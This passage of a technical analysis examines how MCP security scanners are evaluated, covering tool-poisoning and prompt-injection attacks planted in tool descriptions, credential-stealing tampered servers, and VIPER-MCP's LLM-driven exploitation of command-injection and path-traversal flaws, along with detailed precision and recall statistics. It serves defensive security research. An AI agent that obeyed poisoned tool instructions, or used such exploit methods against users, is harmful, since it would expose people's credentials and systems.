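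The 30 altered tool lists test the rules more fairly. They replace the published phrases that the rules match with demands worded as compliance requirements or advice, such as an order to read a private key before every file operation. One altered description says only that a tool showing the state of a code repository should always be used with the tool that lists past changes. A legitimate server could include the same sentence as a helpful hint, so a rule broad enough to match it would probably raise many false alerts.

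The study's own detectors did far better, but they were helped by a split that put every type of attack in both the training and the test data. On the full collection of sessions, XGBoost, a decision-tree model, reached an AUROC of 0.988 with this kind of split and 0.850 when the researchers held out whole families of attacks.

### Labels based on intent and labels based on effect

Zhao and colleagues label a generated server malicious if they put a malicious part in it, and they report no test of whether each of the 120 attacks works on a model. The kernel-level study labels a session malicious only if the server was tampered with and the recordings show the traces the attack should leave, such as a program opening a credentials file and then sending data to a planted address. Each tampered version comes with a written test for those traces.

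| Session | Label by intent | Label in the kernel-level study |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses an original server | Harmless | Harmless |
| A tampered tool steals the planted credentials | Malicious | Malicious |
| The agent never calls the tampered tool ("dormant") | Malicious | Harmless |
| The agent calls it, but the expected traces don't appear ("latent") | Malicious | Left out as ambiguous |
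| The attack is of a type that leaves no traces the test could find | Malicious | Harmless |

The study's label doesn't depend only on harm either. Some of the written tests look for the planted words in the tool list, and a poisoned description can match such a test without causing damage. Of the 141 attack designs in the collection, some of which don't involve MCP servers, 57 have a test that uses the tool list or the conversation, and 70 have a test that uses system calls alone. The other 14 have no test because their attacks leave no trace in either record. Their sessions count as harmless even when the attack works, for example when a tool quietly changes the content it returns.

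Labelling dormant sessions as harmless makes sense for the study's main purpose, because its detectors help an auditor check whether anything bad happened in a finished session. The labels are less suitable for testing a scanner that runs before installation, because a correct warning about a dormant attack counts as a false positive.

### How relabelling could change the score

Relabelling by intent would count the dormant sessions, and those with traceless attacks, as malicious. The effect on the scanner's score depends on how many of the 1,140 sessions labelled harmless would change label, and on how many of the 186 supposedly false alerts were for those sessions. In the whole collection, 53% of the sessions labelled harmless used nothing malicious, 44% were dormant and 3% had traceless attacks. If the 1,140 sessions had the same proportions, about 609 would involve original servers and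 531 tampered ones, and the number of malicious sessions would rise from 731 to about 1,262.

| Labelling and assumption | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published labels | 15.9% | 16.3% | 38.4% |
| By intent, all 186 alerts on tampered servers | 23.9% | 0% | 100% |
| By intent, alerts spread evenly | 16.1% | 16.3% | 67.2% |
| By intent, all 186 alerts on original servers | 9.2% | 30.5% | 38.4% |

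The same 302 alerts could therefore come from a scanner that makes no mistakes or from one that flags original servers three times as often as tampered ones. In the middle case, precision rises to 67%, but so does prevalence, so an alert still gives no information about whether a server was tampered with. This case is probably the closest to the truth. Most of the tampered versions have the same tool lists as the originals, and the rules mostly missed the new wording in the others, so tampered servers are unlikely to set off many more alerts.

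The low recall doesn't depend on these assumptions, because the scanner raised only 302 alerts. In the most favourable case, exactly 186 of the 1,140 sessions used tampered servers and the scanner flagged all 186, which would make recall 302 / 917, or 33%. Adding back the 22 ambiguous sessions, and assuming the scanner flagged them all, would raise it to 35%. Relabelling could therefore overturn the finding that the alerts are no better than chance, but not the finding that this engine misses most tampered servers.

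### When the model changes the label

A label based on effect also depends on the agent. In a separate test of their hand-built servers, Zhao and colleagues ran each attack 15 times for each combination of host application and model. With GPT-4o in fast-agent, an open-source framework for building agents, the attack from the server with the poisoned tool description succeeded every time. When they replaced fast-agent's default instructions to the model with those of the code editor Cursor, it succeeded only once in 15 runs.

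Both sets of runs used the same server, so labels based on effect would change a scanner's precision even if its alerts stayed the same, as with MCPTox. Results also varied by model. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro always chose a malicious resource with an attractive description, while OpenAI's o3 chose it in only 13.3% of runs.

Labels based on intent avoid this, but only the builder knows the intent. Zhao and colleagues include tools with exaggerated descriptions, meant to make the model choose them over others, and note that the motive may be commercial. The same description counts as malicious in their test set but as bad marketing in a public directory. Neither a scanner nor a person who later reviews its alerts can distinguish the two from the text alone.

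Builders of malicious servers know what they planted and can record what it did, so they can store both kinds of label with the same data. For Cisco's scanner, the evaluator would score each distinct tool list once, using the 30 altered lists to measure recall and the 31 originals to measure the false positive rate. The 52 tampered versions with unchanged lists would go in a separate row, because the engine can't detect tampering that leaves the list unchanged. An alert would count as a detection only if the original list didn't also trigger it. This smaller test would be less precise than the session counts imply. Even with no alerts on the 31 originals, it could only rule out false positive rates above about 9%, so a firm estimate would need several hundred unmodified servers.

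## Servers with reproduced vulnerabilities

Experimenters who build malicious servers know exactly what they planted, but they have to invent the attacks. A test set of vulnerable servers can instead use mistakes that real developers made. A reported security flaw often gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and the project's version history usually still contains the flawed code. An evaluator can run the flawed version and check whether a scanner detects the flaw.

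The main comparison on servers with reproduced vulnerabilities is in the May 2026 paper on VIPER-MCP, a program that looks for flaws in MCP servers and then tries to exploit them. The paper compares it with MCPSafetyScanner and Cisco's MCP Scanner on 260 servers. VIPER-MCP did much better than both, but more than half of the vulnerable servers came from its own findings, and according to the paper, Cisco's scanner never read the code that contained the flaws.

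### What an exploit adds to a label

VIPER-MCP looks for taint-style vulnerabilities, in which text from a caller reaches a sensitive function without an adequate check. It covers command injection, path traversal, and server-side request forgery, where an attacker chooses where the server sends requests. It first uses the code scanner CodeQL to trace paths from a tool's parameters to such functions. A language model then writes ordinary-sounding requests that should lead an AI agent to call the tool with a harmful value. The agent works with the running server, where hooks record what reaches the sensitive function. VIPER-MCP rewrites and retries failed requests, which takes about 15 minutes per server on average.

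An alert from a code scanner alone is weak ground truth, since a check elsewhere in the program may stop the harmful value, or no tool may ever reach the faulty line. VIPER-MCP grades each attempt by how far it got:

1. Nothing relevant happened.
2. The agent called the tool, but the harmful value did not reach the sensitive function.
3. The value reached the function.
4. The value reached the function, but something in the test environment, such as a missing program, blocked the effect.
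5. The effect appeared, for example as a new file or the output of a command.

VIPER-MCP scanned 39,884 public server repositories and found 106 previously unknown flaws. This count includes only flaws that reached the last stage.

Agents make vulnerabilities harder to reproduce. One tool in a server called lanhu-mcp takes a project number from a web address and puts it into a file path without checking it. When a request contained a path instead of a number, the agent "corrected" it, and VIPER-MCP needed five rounds to get a harmful value through. Command injection in another server, context-sync, took eight rounds because the agent kept neutralising the special characters. A tester who stopped after one attempt would have labelled both servers safe.

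An observable effect alone also can't distinguish a flaw from a risky capability. VIPER-MCP's list of CVEs includes command injection in a server called command-executor-mcp-server. A tool built to run commands produces such an effect when it works as designed, so the label has to specify which commands the tool should have refused.

### The 260 servers and the results

The vulnerable set has 130 servers. VIPER-MCP found the flaws in 67 of them during the large scan, and all of these flaws now have CVE numbers. One repository appears twice in the list of those CVEs, so the 67 may cover slightly fewer distinct servers. The other 63 come from CVEs that were already public, dated 2025 and 2026. A keyword search gave 146 candidates, and the researchers removed flaws in clients and development libraries, as well as servers in languages that VIPER-MCP can't analyse. They rebuilt the remaining servers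 at the vulnerable version and confirmed that each one ran. The evidence is stronger for the 67, where an effect was observed, than for the 63, which have a CVE record, a manual check and a working server.

The benign set contains 130 servers from the public collection, matched to the vulnerable ones by language and number of tools. Two security experts audited each server independently, settled disagreements together, and confirmed that none had an exploitable taint-style flaw.

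All the language-model components in the comparison used OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The paper gives no version number for Cisco's scanner.

| Tool | Vulnerable servers flagged (of 130) | False negative rate | Benign servers flagged (of 130) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 120 | 7.7% | 0 | 0% |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 47 | 63.8% | 56 | 43.1% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner, with its LLM judge | 35 | 73.1% | 32 | 24.6% |

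MCPSafetyScanner flagged more benign servers than vulnerable ones, and Cisco's scanner flagged almost equal numbers of each. The OWASP Benchmark scores a scanner by its recall minus its false positive rate. On that measure, VIPER-MCP scores 92 points, Cisco's scanner 2 and MCPSafetyScanner −7. The last two scores could differ from zero by chance, so an alert from either of those scanners gives almost no information about whether a server has a taint-style flaw.

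Many of the rival scanners' correct detections may also be coincidences. Cisco's scanner flagged 35 of the 130 vulnerable servers, but it would flag about 32 of them if it flags 24.6% of servers for reasons unrelated to these flaws.

### Positives that the winner found

The test set includes 67 servers because VIPER-MCP had already exploited them in its own scan, so the tool could hardly miss them. This gave it an advantage, as windshock's mcp-guard had in its maker's lab. A tool that found its own 67 flaws and none of the 63 outside flaws would still have a recall of 52% on this set, and one that also found half of the outside flaws would have 76%.

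The paper attributes VIPER-MCP's ten misses to types of flaw that it does not model, such as SQL injection. It must model the types of flaw it found itself, so all ten misses should be among the 63 outside CVEs. The results tables give only totals for the 130 servers, but the miss rate for the outside group would then be 10/63, or 15.9%, about twice the published 7.7% for all 130. With so few servers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 27%.

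VIPER-MCP still leads on the outside servers after this correction. It caught at least 53 of the 63 (84%). MCPSafetyScanner caught 47 servers in total, so it caught at most 47 of the 63 (75%), and Cisco's scanner caught at most 35 (56%). These limits hold however the other two scanners' detections were divided between the two groups, but the size of VIPER-MCP's lead is unknown.

Even the outside group may favour VIPER-MCP, which watches a list of 367 sensitive functions. If its developers used the public CVEs to compile that list, they built the tool with some of the test answers.

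The result also depends on the model. The makers repeated the test on the vulnerable set with five other models, in 25 combinations of attack writer and agent. The best combination exploited 88 of the 130 servers, compared with 120 for GPT-5.4. No combination in which Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the attacks exploited more than two, because the model refused. The 7.7% therefore applies only to VIPER-MCP with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also has an advantage here, because the makers used it in the scan that found the 67 flaws.

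VIPER-MCP raised no alerts on the 130 benign servers, which rules out a false positive rate above about 2.3%. This is limited evidence of a low rate, because VIPER-MCP reported only 106 flaws in 39,884 repositories. At that frequency, a random sample of 130 would produce no alerts about 71% of the time, even if every alert were wrong. The large scan is better evidence, because the false positive rate would be below 0.3% even if all 106 findings were false, though this counts only findings that reached the last stage.

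### Reading descriptions to find flaws in code

Cisco's LLM judge reads tool definitions, while taint-style flaws are in the code behind them. The paper attributes the scanner's misses to this, and its false alerts to the judge treating powerful tools as unsafe.

Cisco's behavioural engine does read code. According to Cisco's article on it, the engine treats every tool parameter as untrusted and detects unsafe input handling that allows command injection. By version 4.6.0, it supported ten languages, including all three in the vulnerable set, according to Cisco's package page. The paper describes only checks on descriptions and configurations, so its 73.1% result applies to the LLM judge, not the whole product. Cisco's article gives no recall figure for the behavioural engine, so it is unclear whether the engine would do much better.

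The same explanation doesn't apply to MCPSafetyScanner, which calls a server's tools to look for weaknesses. But VIPER-MCP changed MCPSafetyScanner's instructions so that it answered "vulnerable" or "benign" instead of writing its usual prose. A report that lists the possible dangers of a file tool contains useful warnings but doesn't naturally reduce to a yes or no. VIPER-MCP could have kept the prose and, like Zhao and colleagues, credited only reports that identified the actual flaw. That rule would probably have removed many of the 56 false alerts and some of the 47 correct ones.

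Some of the rival scanners' false positives may be correct warnings about other kinds of flaws. The experts checked the benign servers only for taint-style flaws, so a server with no authentication could still count as benign, and a warning about the missing authentication would count as a false positive.

VIPER-MCP's comparison can be defended against the complaint about scope, because buyers may expect this coverage. In its launch post, Cisco describes MCP Scanner as "designed to identify vulnerabilities in MCP servers" before companies integrate them. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) credits MCPSafetyScanner with accurate detection of known vulnerabilities. A user who runs Cisco's LLM judge and sees no alert could conclude that the server is safe to install, but the judge raised no alert on 95 of the 130 vulnerable servers. The comparison is a good measure of how often that user would be misled.

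Results on servers with reproduced vulnerabilities are a poor guide to which scanner is best overall. VIPER-MCP, for example, searches for paths from a parameter to a dangerous function, and a hidden instruction in a tool description creates no such path. It would probably catch almost nothing on a set of poisoned descriptions like MCPTox.

### What CVE-based sets leave out

Researchers who start from the CVE catalogue have to decide which entries concern the Model Context Protocol, because "MCP" has other meanings in fields such as chip packaging and industrial control. Two groups ran similar searches up to February 2026 and got very different sets of entries.

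| Source | Search result | Server vulnerabilities kept |
|---|---|---|
| *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* | 119 records | 11 (plus 13 in clients and development libraries) |
| *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) | 116 entries | 35 |

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* kept a record only if its description explicitly placed MCP in an AI context, and dropped records with incomplete information. These filters may explain part of the gap. Fourteen of the 24 records in the smaller set are dated January 2025, mostly because the sources gave only the year and the researchers' program filled in 1 January. An evaluator who used those dates to separate old flaws from new ones when checking for leakage would put recent flaws in the old group.

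Such sets contain almost no malicious servers, because CVE records mostly describe mistakes in legitimate software. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* treats tool poisoning as a separate class of attack from the flaws it collected. High recall on a CVE-based set is therefore weak evidence that a scanner would catch a server built to steal data.

Flaws that nobody has reported are missing too. The second group in the table also searched the advisories and issue reports of 100 server projects on GitHub, which raised its total from 35 vulnerabilities to 53, but this larger set still contains only flaws that somebody noticed. People tend to notice flaws that match known patterns or that their tools can find. Scanners look for the same patterns, so their recall is probably higher on reported flaws than on all flaws.

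Testing a scanner only on the languages it supports can also raise its measured recall. VIPER-MCP handles Python, TypeScript and JavaScript, which its developers estimate cover 83.7% of the MCP ecosystem. If servers in other languages are vulnerable equally often and the tool catches none of their flaws, its 84% recall on outside CVEs falls to about 70% across all languages.

Reproducing a vulnerability also requires a running server. Some servers need a paid account, company credentials or special equipment, and VIPER-MCP did not use live services to get around this. Servers that connect to company systems may therefore be underrepresented, although a flaw in one of them could do more damage than one in a hobby project.

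This may also explain why the large scan found so little. If VIPER-MCP had caught 84% of the unreported taint-style flaws in the 39,884 repositories, there would be about 126 of them, or one per 317 repositories. That seems low, given that the 100 GitHub projects added 18 vulnerabilities to the other group's list. Those 18 are not necessarily taint-style, however, and the projects may have had more scrutiny than most. VIPER-MCP's recall is probably lower on servers that nobody has prepared for a test.

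Testing servers that are already online avoids the rebuilding step. *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed that 640 MCP servers were reachable over the internet and fully tested 414 of them by interacting with them. Its findings include 68 vulnerabilities that now have entries in GitHub's advisory database. According to the paper, servers in production may differ substantially from their public listings, so a scan of the published code may not cover the server that users connect to. But findings from live servers are hard to reuse as a test set because the owner can change the server at any time.

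When developers have fixed a flaw, the fixed release is a better control than an unrelated benign server. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* describes two flaws in mcp-server-git, Anthropic's server for the version-control program Git. One let callers slip harmful options into Git commands, and the other let them reach repositories outside the permitted one. Version 2025.12.17 fixed both. The releases before and after the fix form a test pair like MCPGoat's flawed and repaired challenges, except that real developers made the mistakes.

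## Hand-checking scanner alerts on public servers

Most public MCP servers have neither a CVE record nor a planted attack, so there is no existing ground truth for scoring a scanner on them. Evaluators instead run scanners on a large collection of servers, read the code or description behind all or a sample of the alerts, and decide whether each one is correct. The share of correct alerts is the scanner's precision on software that people install, which fixtures and planted attacks can't measure.

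Chen, An and colleagues (2026) hand-checked scanner alerts on the largest scale, in *Rethinking MCP Security*. They built MCPZoo, a collection of 64,611 unique servers, with the help of AI agents that take code repositories, work out what each server needs, try to start it, and repair what fails. More than 37,288 of the servers respond to real protocol requests, so researchers can test them while they run. The first release, described in *MCPZoo* (2025), had 129,059 servers, 16,356 of them runnable, so a result cited as "on MCPZoo" is ambiguous unless the citation names the release.

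Together, the existing scanners flagged 96.89% of the servers as risky. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. The scanners' results were also clearly inconsistent with one another.

The scanners' combined verdict flagged 96.89% of servers, so a flag carries almost no information. Even if the scanners flagged every bad server, the share of bad servers among the flagged ones would be only 1/0.9689, or about 1.03, times the share among all servers. If 30% of all servers were bad, at most 31% of the flagged ones would be. A single scanner may be more selective.

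The precision finding applies to individual alerts, so it doesn't mean that half of the flagged servers are fine. If each alert independently had a 50% chance of being right, a server with five alerts would have a 97% chance of at least one real problem. The true figure would be lower because alerts on one server tend to be right or wrong together.

### Twenty-seven alerts on 433 tools

AppSec Santa's April 2026 audit covered only 33 servers, but its author, Suphi Cankurt, reviewed every alert from Cisco's scanner and published the results. Version 4.3.0 of the scanner, using only its pattern rules, raised 27 alerts across 433 tools.

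| Cankurt's verdict | Alerts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions to the model | 8 | A documentation tool says that the model must call it before another tool |
| Functions the tool openly offers | 10 | A browser tool takes screenshots |
| Clear errors | 3 | A rule for personal data matches the word "name" in a tool that returns project details |
| Genuine concerns | 6 | A file search that could find private keys |

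Of the 27 alerts, 21 were false, or roughly 78%. Cankurt calls this the false positive rate, but that rate is the share of harmless tools that set off an alert. If it were 78%, the scanner would have flagged more than 330 tools, and it flagged 25.

The published list of alerts is detailed enough to work out the false positive rate. The six genuine alerts concern five tools on three servers, and the other 21 concern 20 tools on seven servers.

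| Unit | Wrongly flagged | Items without a genuine concern | False positive rate | False alert share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 20 | 428 | 4.7% | 80% |
| Servers | 7 | 30 | 23% | 70% |

Both false positive rates assume that the tools without alerts are harmless, which nobody checked. Errors also clustered on certain servers. The servers had 13 tools on average, so independent errors at 4.7% per tool would have given about 46% of servers a false alert. The actual rate per server was lower, and one browser server alone received nine alerts.

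All eight alerts for prompt injection came from one rule, which matches sentences saying that "you" or "the user" must or should call the tool. It flagged context7, a documentation server with about 57,600 GitHub stars, whose description says "You MUST call this function" before using a second tool. Developers write such sentences because the second tool needs the first one's output. Another rule, which looks for script tags, flagged a tool whose description says that it removes them.

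Deleting the first rule would stop the false alerts but would also let some attacks through, because many of MCPTox's poisoned descriptions use the same kind of sentence. Cisco's language-model judge might distinguish harmless descriptions from poisoned ones, but the audit's results cover only the rules.

Invariant Labs' mcp-scan 0.4.3 raised 37 alerts on the same 33 servers. It requests the tool list twice and reports any change, and it reported a change on every server. Cankurt judged all of these changes benign. A check that fires on every server can't help a user find one that has carried out a rug pull.

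### One alert, two verdicts

Cankurt gives opposite verdicts on one alert, in which Cisco's scanner labelled `pg_manage_query`, a tool for managing database queries, as tool poisoning. Cankurt counts the alert as a false positive in the review by category because the description accurately states what the tool does. But Cankurt also includes it in the final list of genuine concerns because the tool's power over a database "deserves more scrutiny".

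The alert is wrong as a claim of poisoning, because the description has no hidden instruction, but it is a fair warning about a risky capability. Counting it as false would lower the scanner's precision from 22% to 19%.

The same ambiguity affects the whole audit. Cankurt accepts alerts on a file search and on a tool that creates database functions, although both tools openly offer these capabilities, but counts alerts on a browser tool that runs JavaScript as false because running JavaScript is its purpose. Applying one definition to all 27 alerts gives very different scores.

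| What counts as a correct alert | Correct alerts (of 27) | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The description contains a hidden malicious instruction | 0 | 0% |
| Cankurt's own verdicts | 6 | 22% |
| The tool has a risky capability, including control of a browser | 15 | 56% |

The last row adds nine of the ten alerts on openly offered functions and leaves out the one on removing script tags.

Cankurt later handled this better with a third scanner, mcp-audit 0.14.1, recording separately for each alert whether the scanner detected the condition correctly, whether the condition matters for security, whether an attacker could exploit it, and whether the test set-up caused it. mcp-audit reported that seven of ten remote servers had no authentication. Four were open to anyone. The other three had no authentication in their configuration, but the live servers required it. All seven alerts were therefore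 correct about the configuration, but only four identified a real danger, a difference that a single true-or-false label would have hidden.

### Reviewers with different rules

The same effect makes precision figures from different studies hard to compare. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, by Li and Gao, reports the best figure. Their program, MCPInspect, found vulnerable code in 377 servers listed on the registry mcp.so. They picked 41 of these servers at random, read the code, and found that MCPInspect was wrong about four, a precision of 90%. With 41 servers, the 95% confidence interval is about 77% to 96%.

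Li and Gao accepted an alert if a tool's parameter flowed into a dangerous function without validation. Their rule doesn't depend on whether an attacker can reach the tool or whether the tool is meant to run code, so a server built to execute code snippets could satisfy it while working as intended.

In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro applied a much stricter rule. They used language models to search in stages for flaws in more than 19,000 MCP server repositories.

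| Stage | Flaws remaining |
|---|---|
| An agent running on Google's Gemini reads the code and reports possible flaws | 17,558 |
| The same model, with a new prompt, removes obvious errors | Over 15,000 |
| The researchers draw a random sample | 2,287 |
| An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the sample against the code | 438 |
| People read what is left | 93 |

The Claude stage had a precision of 21% (93 of 438 findings). Most of its errors, 56.4% of all 438 findings, ignored the code's context. Sometimes the agent reported that a caller could change a database through an injection flaw, although the server already let callers change it. In other cases, the flaw was in a server that runs on the user's own machine, where an attacker who could reach the server directly would already have better options. Li and Gao's rule would count some of these findings as correct.

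The researchers' rejections are not all clear-cut. They note that 17% of the findings rejected for context involve remote code execution flaws that an attacker who controls the connection to the language model could exploit. Counting these roughly 42 findings as correct would raise the precision to about 31%.

They also decided that missing authentication is not a vulnerability, because most MCP servers have none. They told the agent to ignore it, but the agent reported it anyway in 17% of cases. Other reviewers treat it as the main problem. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) lists unauthenticated network access as the most common confirmed weakness among servers in the official MCP registry.

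The registry study has the most careful hand-check of the group. Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 servers with 31 patterns and got 4,719 findings. He drew 42 findings for each of seven types of problem, at most one per server, and shuffled them so that the reviewer would not judge long runs of one type. The reviewer had a written rule for each type, and undecidable cases counted as scanner errors.

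| Type of finding | Correct (of 42) | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency without a fixed version | 39 | 93% |
| Caller's credential forwarded to another service | 33 | 79% |
| Network access without authentication | 30 | 71% |
| Unchecked outgoing web request | 30 | 71% |
| Insecure handling of secrets | 16 | 38% |
| Overly broad permissions | 10 | 24% |
| Command injection | 7 | 17% |

A pattern can recognise a missing version number from the text alone. Command injection depends on what happens to a value later, which a pattern can't follow, so most of the command injection alerts were wrong. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated share of servers with command injection from 1.06% to 0.18%.

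Kraishan reports a pooled precision of 56% on a sample with equal numbers of each alert type. On public servers, unauthenticated access alone makes up more than half of the flagged cases. Weighting each type by the number of servers it affects gives a precision of about 68%. An evaluator who samples each type equally should report both figures, because the pooled one depends on how many rare types the scanner covers.

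| Study | What people checked | Share correct | Rule for a correct alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppSec Santa | All 27 alerts from Cisco's rules | 22% | The reviewer sees a genuine security concern |
| Li and Gao | 41 flagged servers | 90% | A parameter reaches a dangerous function unchecked |
| Oliveira and Fiser | 438 flaws reported by an AI agent | 21% | An attacker could realistically exploit it, and it isn't just missing authentication |
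| Kraishan | 294 findings | 56% | A written rule for each type |

This table can't be used to rank the scanners, because each row has a different scanner, set of servers and labelling rule. Measuring how much of the difference between rows comes from judgement would require at least two reviewers to apply the same rule to the same alerts. One person did all the labelling for Kraishan's study and apparently for AppSec Santa's, so neither study could measure how often reviewers agree.

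Some scanner makers rely on the server's maintainer to judge whether an alert is correct. SpiderRating sends proposed fixes to projects and treats each accepted fix as proof that its scanner found a real issue. Maintainers accepted 6 of 17. Acceptance is a noisy label because maintainers may ignore a valid fix when they are busy or accept a change that fixes nothing out of caution.

The measured error rate also depends on which alerts are checked. SpiderRating's *We Scanned 5,928 MCP Servers, Then Manually Audited the Worst Ones* reviewed the lowest-graded servers and found the scanner wrong 14% of the time. But the company also reports that three of its rules, including the one for prompt injection, are right less than 3% of the time. Results from the worst servers are weak evidence about the alerts that most users see.

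### Rare attacks and many false alerts

Even a scanner with good error rates will raise mostly false alerts if attacks are rare enough. Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries, and MCPInspect found suspicious or vulnerable tool descriptions in 18. Suppose these 18 are all the bad servers, and a scanner has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It would flag about 16 of the bad servers (0.9 × 18) and about 3,350 of the others (0.05 × 67,039), so roughly one alert in 200 would be correct. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each alert would need about seven 40-hour weeks to find the 16.

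In AppSec Santa's audit, Cisco's rules wrongly flagged 4.7% of the tools and 23% of the servers, so assuming a false positive rate of 5% is not pessimistic.

The same formula can be used to work out the recall and false positive rate a scanner needs to reach a given precision. Precision is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the prevalence, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | False alerts | Correct alerts | Precision |
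|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,352 | 16 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 670 | 16 | 2.4% |
| 0.024% | 16 | 16 | 50% |

At least half of the scanner's alerts will be right only if it wrongly flags no more than about one in 4,100 harmless servers. To show this in a test, the scanner would have to check about 12,000 harmless servers without a false alert, many times more than any of the makers' own test sets contain.

The count of 18 is uncertain. It covers only the roughly 31,000 listed servers from which Li and Gao could extract tools. If those 18 are the only bad servers among the 31,000, precision at a 5% false positive rate is still only about 1%. MCPInspect also looked for variations on a well-known phrase for overriding instructions and for tags that attract the model's attention, so it would have missed a plainly worded attack. But most of the 18 were demonstrations, one was the DVMCP training project, and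 five called other tools in their descriptions, apparently without harmful intent, so there may be no actual attacks among them.

northecho's *The MCP Threat Model Has a Blind Spot. 1,139 Servers Prove It* (2026) reports the same absence. Christopher Lusk's scanner, WAINGRO, flagged seven of 1,139 servers for hidden instructions in tool descriptions or parameters, and manual checks confirmed none. Five of the seven appear in the post:

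- Two were security tools that contained attack phrases because they search for them.
- One was a test fixture for a defence against tool poisoning.
- One was an application that addressed instructions to its own model to keep its context clean.
- One was an ordinary parameter description about passing on the chat history.

Finding no attacks in 1,139 servers is compatible with the other estimate. If 18 in 31,000 servers were poisoned, a random sample of 1,139 would contain none about half the time. Even a scanner with perfect recall could only rule out a prevalence above roughly 0.26%, and with a recall of 50%, that limit doubles. The results can only show that blatant poisoning was rare in March 2026, which does not reduce the harm to someone who installs a poisoned server. They do not establish northecho's conclusion that the security community "has been preparing for the wrong fight".

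Lusk checked the alarming alerts far more thoroughly than the ordinary ones. The scanner found credential access in 16% of servers, and the post says some of this is legitimate, since a server often needs a key to call another service. The post later restates the 16% as "one in six servers harvests credentials beyond what it needs", a stronger claim that nothing in the post supports.

AppSec Santa gives a much higher rate of tool poisoning, citing a 2025 study by Hasan and colleagues as having scanned 1,899 servers and found it in 5.5%. According to *AgentBound* (2025), the rate comes from 73 servers that Hasan and colleagues ran through one MCP scanner. That would be four servers, with a confidence interval of about 2% to 13%. The rate also includes any false positives, so a scanner that wrongly flags 5.5% of servers would give the same result even if none were poisoned.

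### Attacks that raise no alert

Hand-checking alerts can measure a scanner's precision but not its recall, because reviewers never see the attacks it missed. Estimating recall requires checking some of the items that the scanner passed.

Oliveira and Fiser's Claude agent discarded 1,849 of the 2,287 sampled flaws before any person saw them. The two researchers assume it kept 60% to 100% of the real ones, and this assumption accounts for most of the width of the range they finally estimate. If only 5% of the discarded flaws were real, the agent would have missed 92, about as many as the 93 that reviewers confirmed, and its recall would be 50%.

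Reviewers could have tested the assumption by checking a random sample of the discarded flaws. If they had read 200 and found none real, they could have concluded with 95% confidence that at most about 28 real flaws were missed, which would put recall at 77% or higher. This would have taken less than half the work of reading the 438.

The researchers then multiplied the 19,000 repositories by 4.1%, the share of sampled candidate flaws that proved real (93 of 2,287), and got about 770. But 4.1% is a share of candidate flaws, not of repositories. Multiplying it by the roughly 15,000 candidates that the sample came from gives about 610 real flaws, in at most that many repositories, since one repository can have several. That is just above the bottom of their published range of 600 to 1,650.

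In Kraishan's study, the reviewer also read 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, and two had a real problem. Kraishan calls this a miss rate of 1.7% and describes it as small. This is the share of unflagged files that have a problem, and it is easy to confuse with the false negative rate, which is the share of problems that the scanner missed.

The difference is large because the scanner left so many files unflagged, about 244,000 of the 248,817 it read. If the 120 were a random sample of those, the 1.7% with a missed problem would correspond to about 4,100 files. Only about 2,600 to 3,200 of the 4,719 findings are correct, so the scanner's recall would be around 40%. Because the sample contained only two missed problems, recall could be anywhere from roughly 15% to 73%. The study's corrected prevalence figures are therefore lower limits, as Kraishan says, and the true values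 may be well above them.

Tool poisoning is so rare that no realistic sample of unflagged servers is large enough to measure recall. At a rate of 18 in 31,000, a reviewer who reads 1,000 random servers will probably find no attacks. Recall has to be measured on planted attacks instead. An evaluator can add poisoned copies of public servers to the batch before scanning, without publishing them, and count how many the scanner flags. Hand-checking the public servers still identifies false alerts, but the planted copies measure recall only for the kinds of attack the evaluator thought to plant.

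### When scanners disagree

Treating agreement among several scanners as ground truth is faster than checking alerts by hand, but it may not be reliable. Two studies of agent skills give detailed figures on how much scanners agree. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that an AI agent can load, and public marketplaces list tens of thousands of them. They aren't MCP servers, but they pose a similar scanning problem.

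In *After the Party* (2026), three scanners returned verdicts on the same 61,990 listings. Of these, 24,148 were flagged by at least one scanner and only 446 by all three. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) also compares three scanners, and 81.9% of the skills with any alert had an alert from only one scanner. Cohen's kappa for pairs of scanners was between 0.045 and 0.082, where 0 is agreement at the level of chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

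If the scanners were all checking for the same thing, at least one would be wrong on each of the 23,702 listings where they disagree. They gave 185,970 verdicts, so at least 12.7% of the verdicts would be wrong. The true share could be higher, because scanners can also be wrong together. The reference judgement in *After the Party* was "flag" for a weighted 24% of the listings that no scanner flagged.

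A majority vote would label an item bad only if at least two of the three scanners flagged it. Under that rule, more than four fifths of the flagged skills in *ClawHub Security Signals* would count as false positives, and a scanner would score worse for finding a problem that the others can't.

Schipper's claim that at most one scanner can be right when scanners disagree about a server holds only if they are checking for the same thing. In AppSec Santa's audit, mcp-scan reported changed definitions on all 33 servers, while Cisco's rules, which look for suspicious phrases, flagged 10. Both could be right about the 23 servers on which they disagree, because a definition can change without containing a suspicious phrase. A reviewer who wants to know which scanner is more accurate has to sort the alerts by claim first.

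Overlap between scanners can be used to estimate how many problems both have missed. Suppose reviewers confirm 20 real problems found by one scanner and 15 found by another, with 10 found by both. The second scanner found 10 of the first one's 20, so if the scanners miss problems independently, its recall is about 50% and there are about 15 / 0.5 = 30 problems in all. Together the scanners found 25, so both missed about five. The independence assumption is weak for MCP scanners, because two scanners that look for published phrases will miss the same reworded attacks, and the estimate will be too low.

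### "Nothing found" and "never examined"

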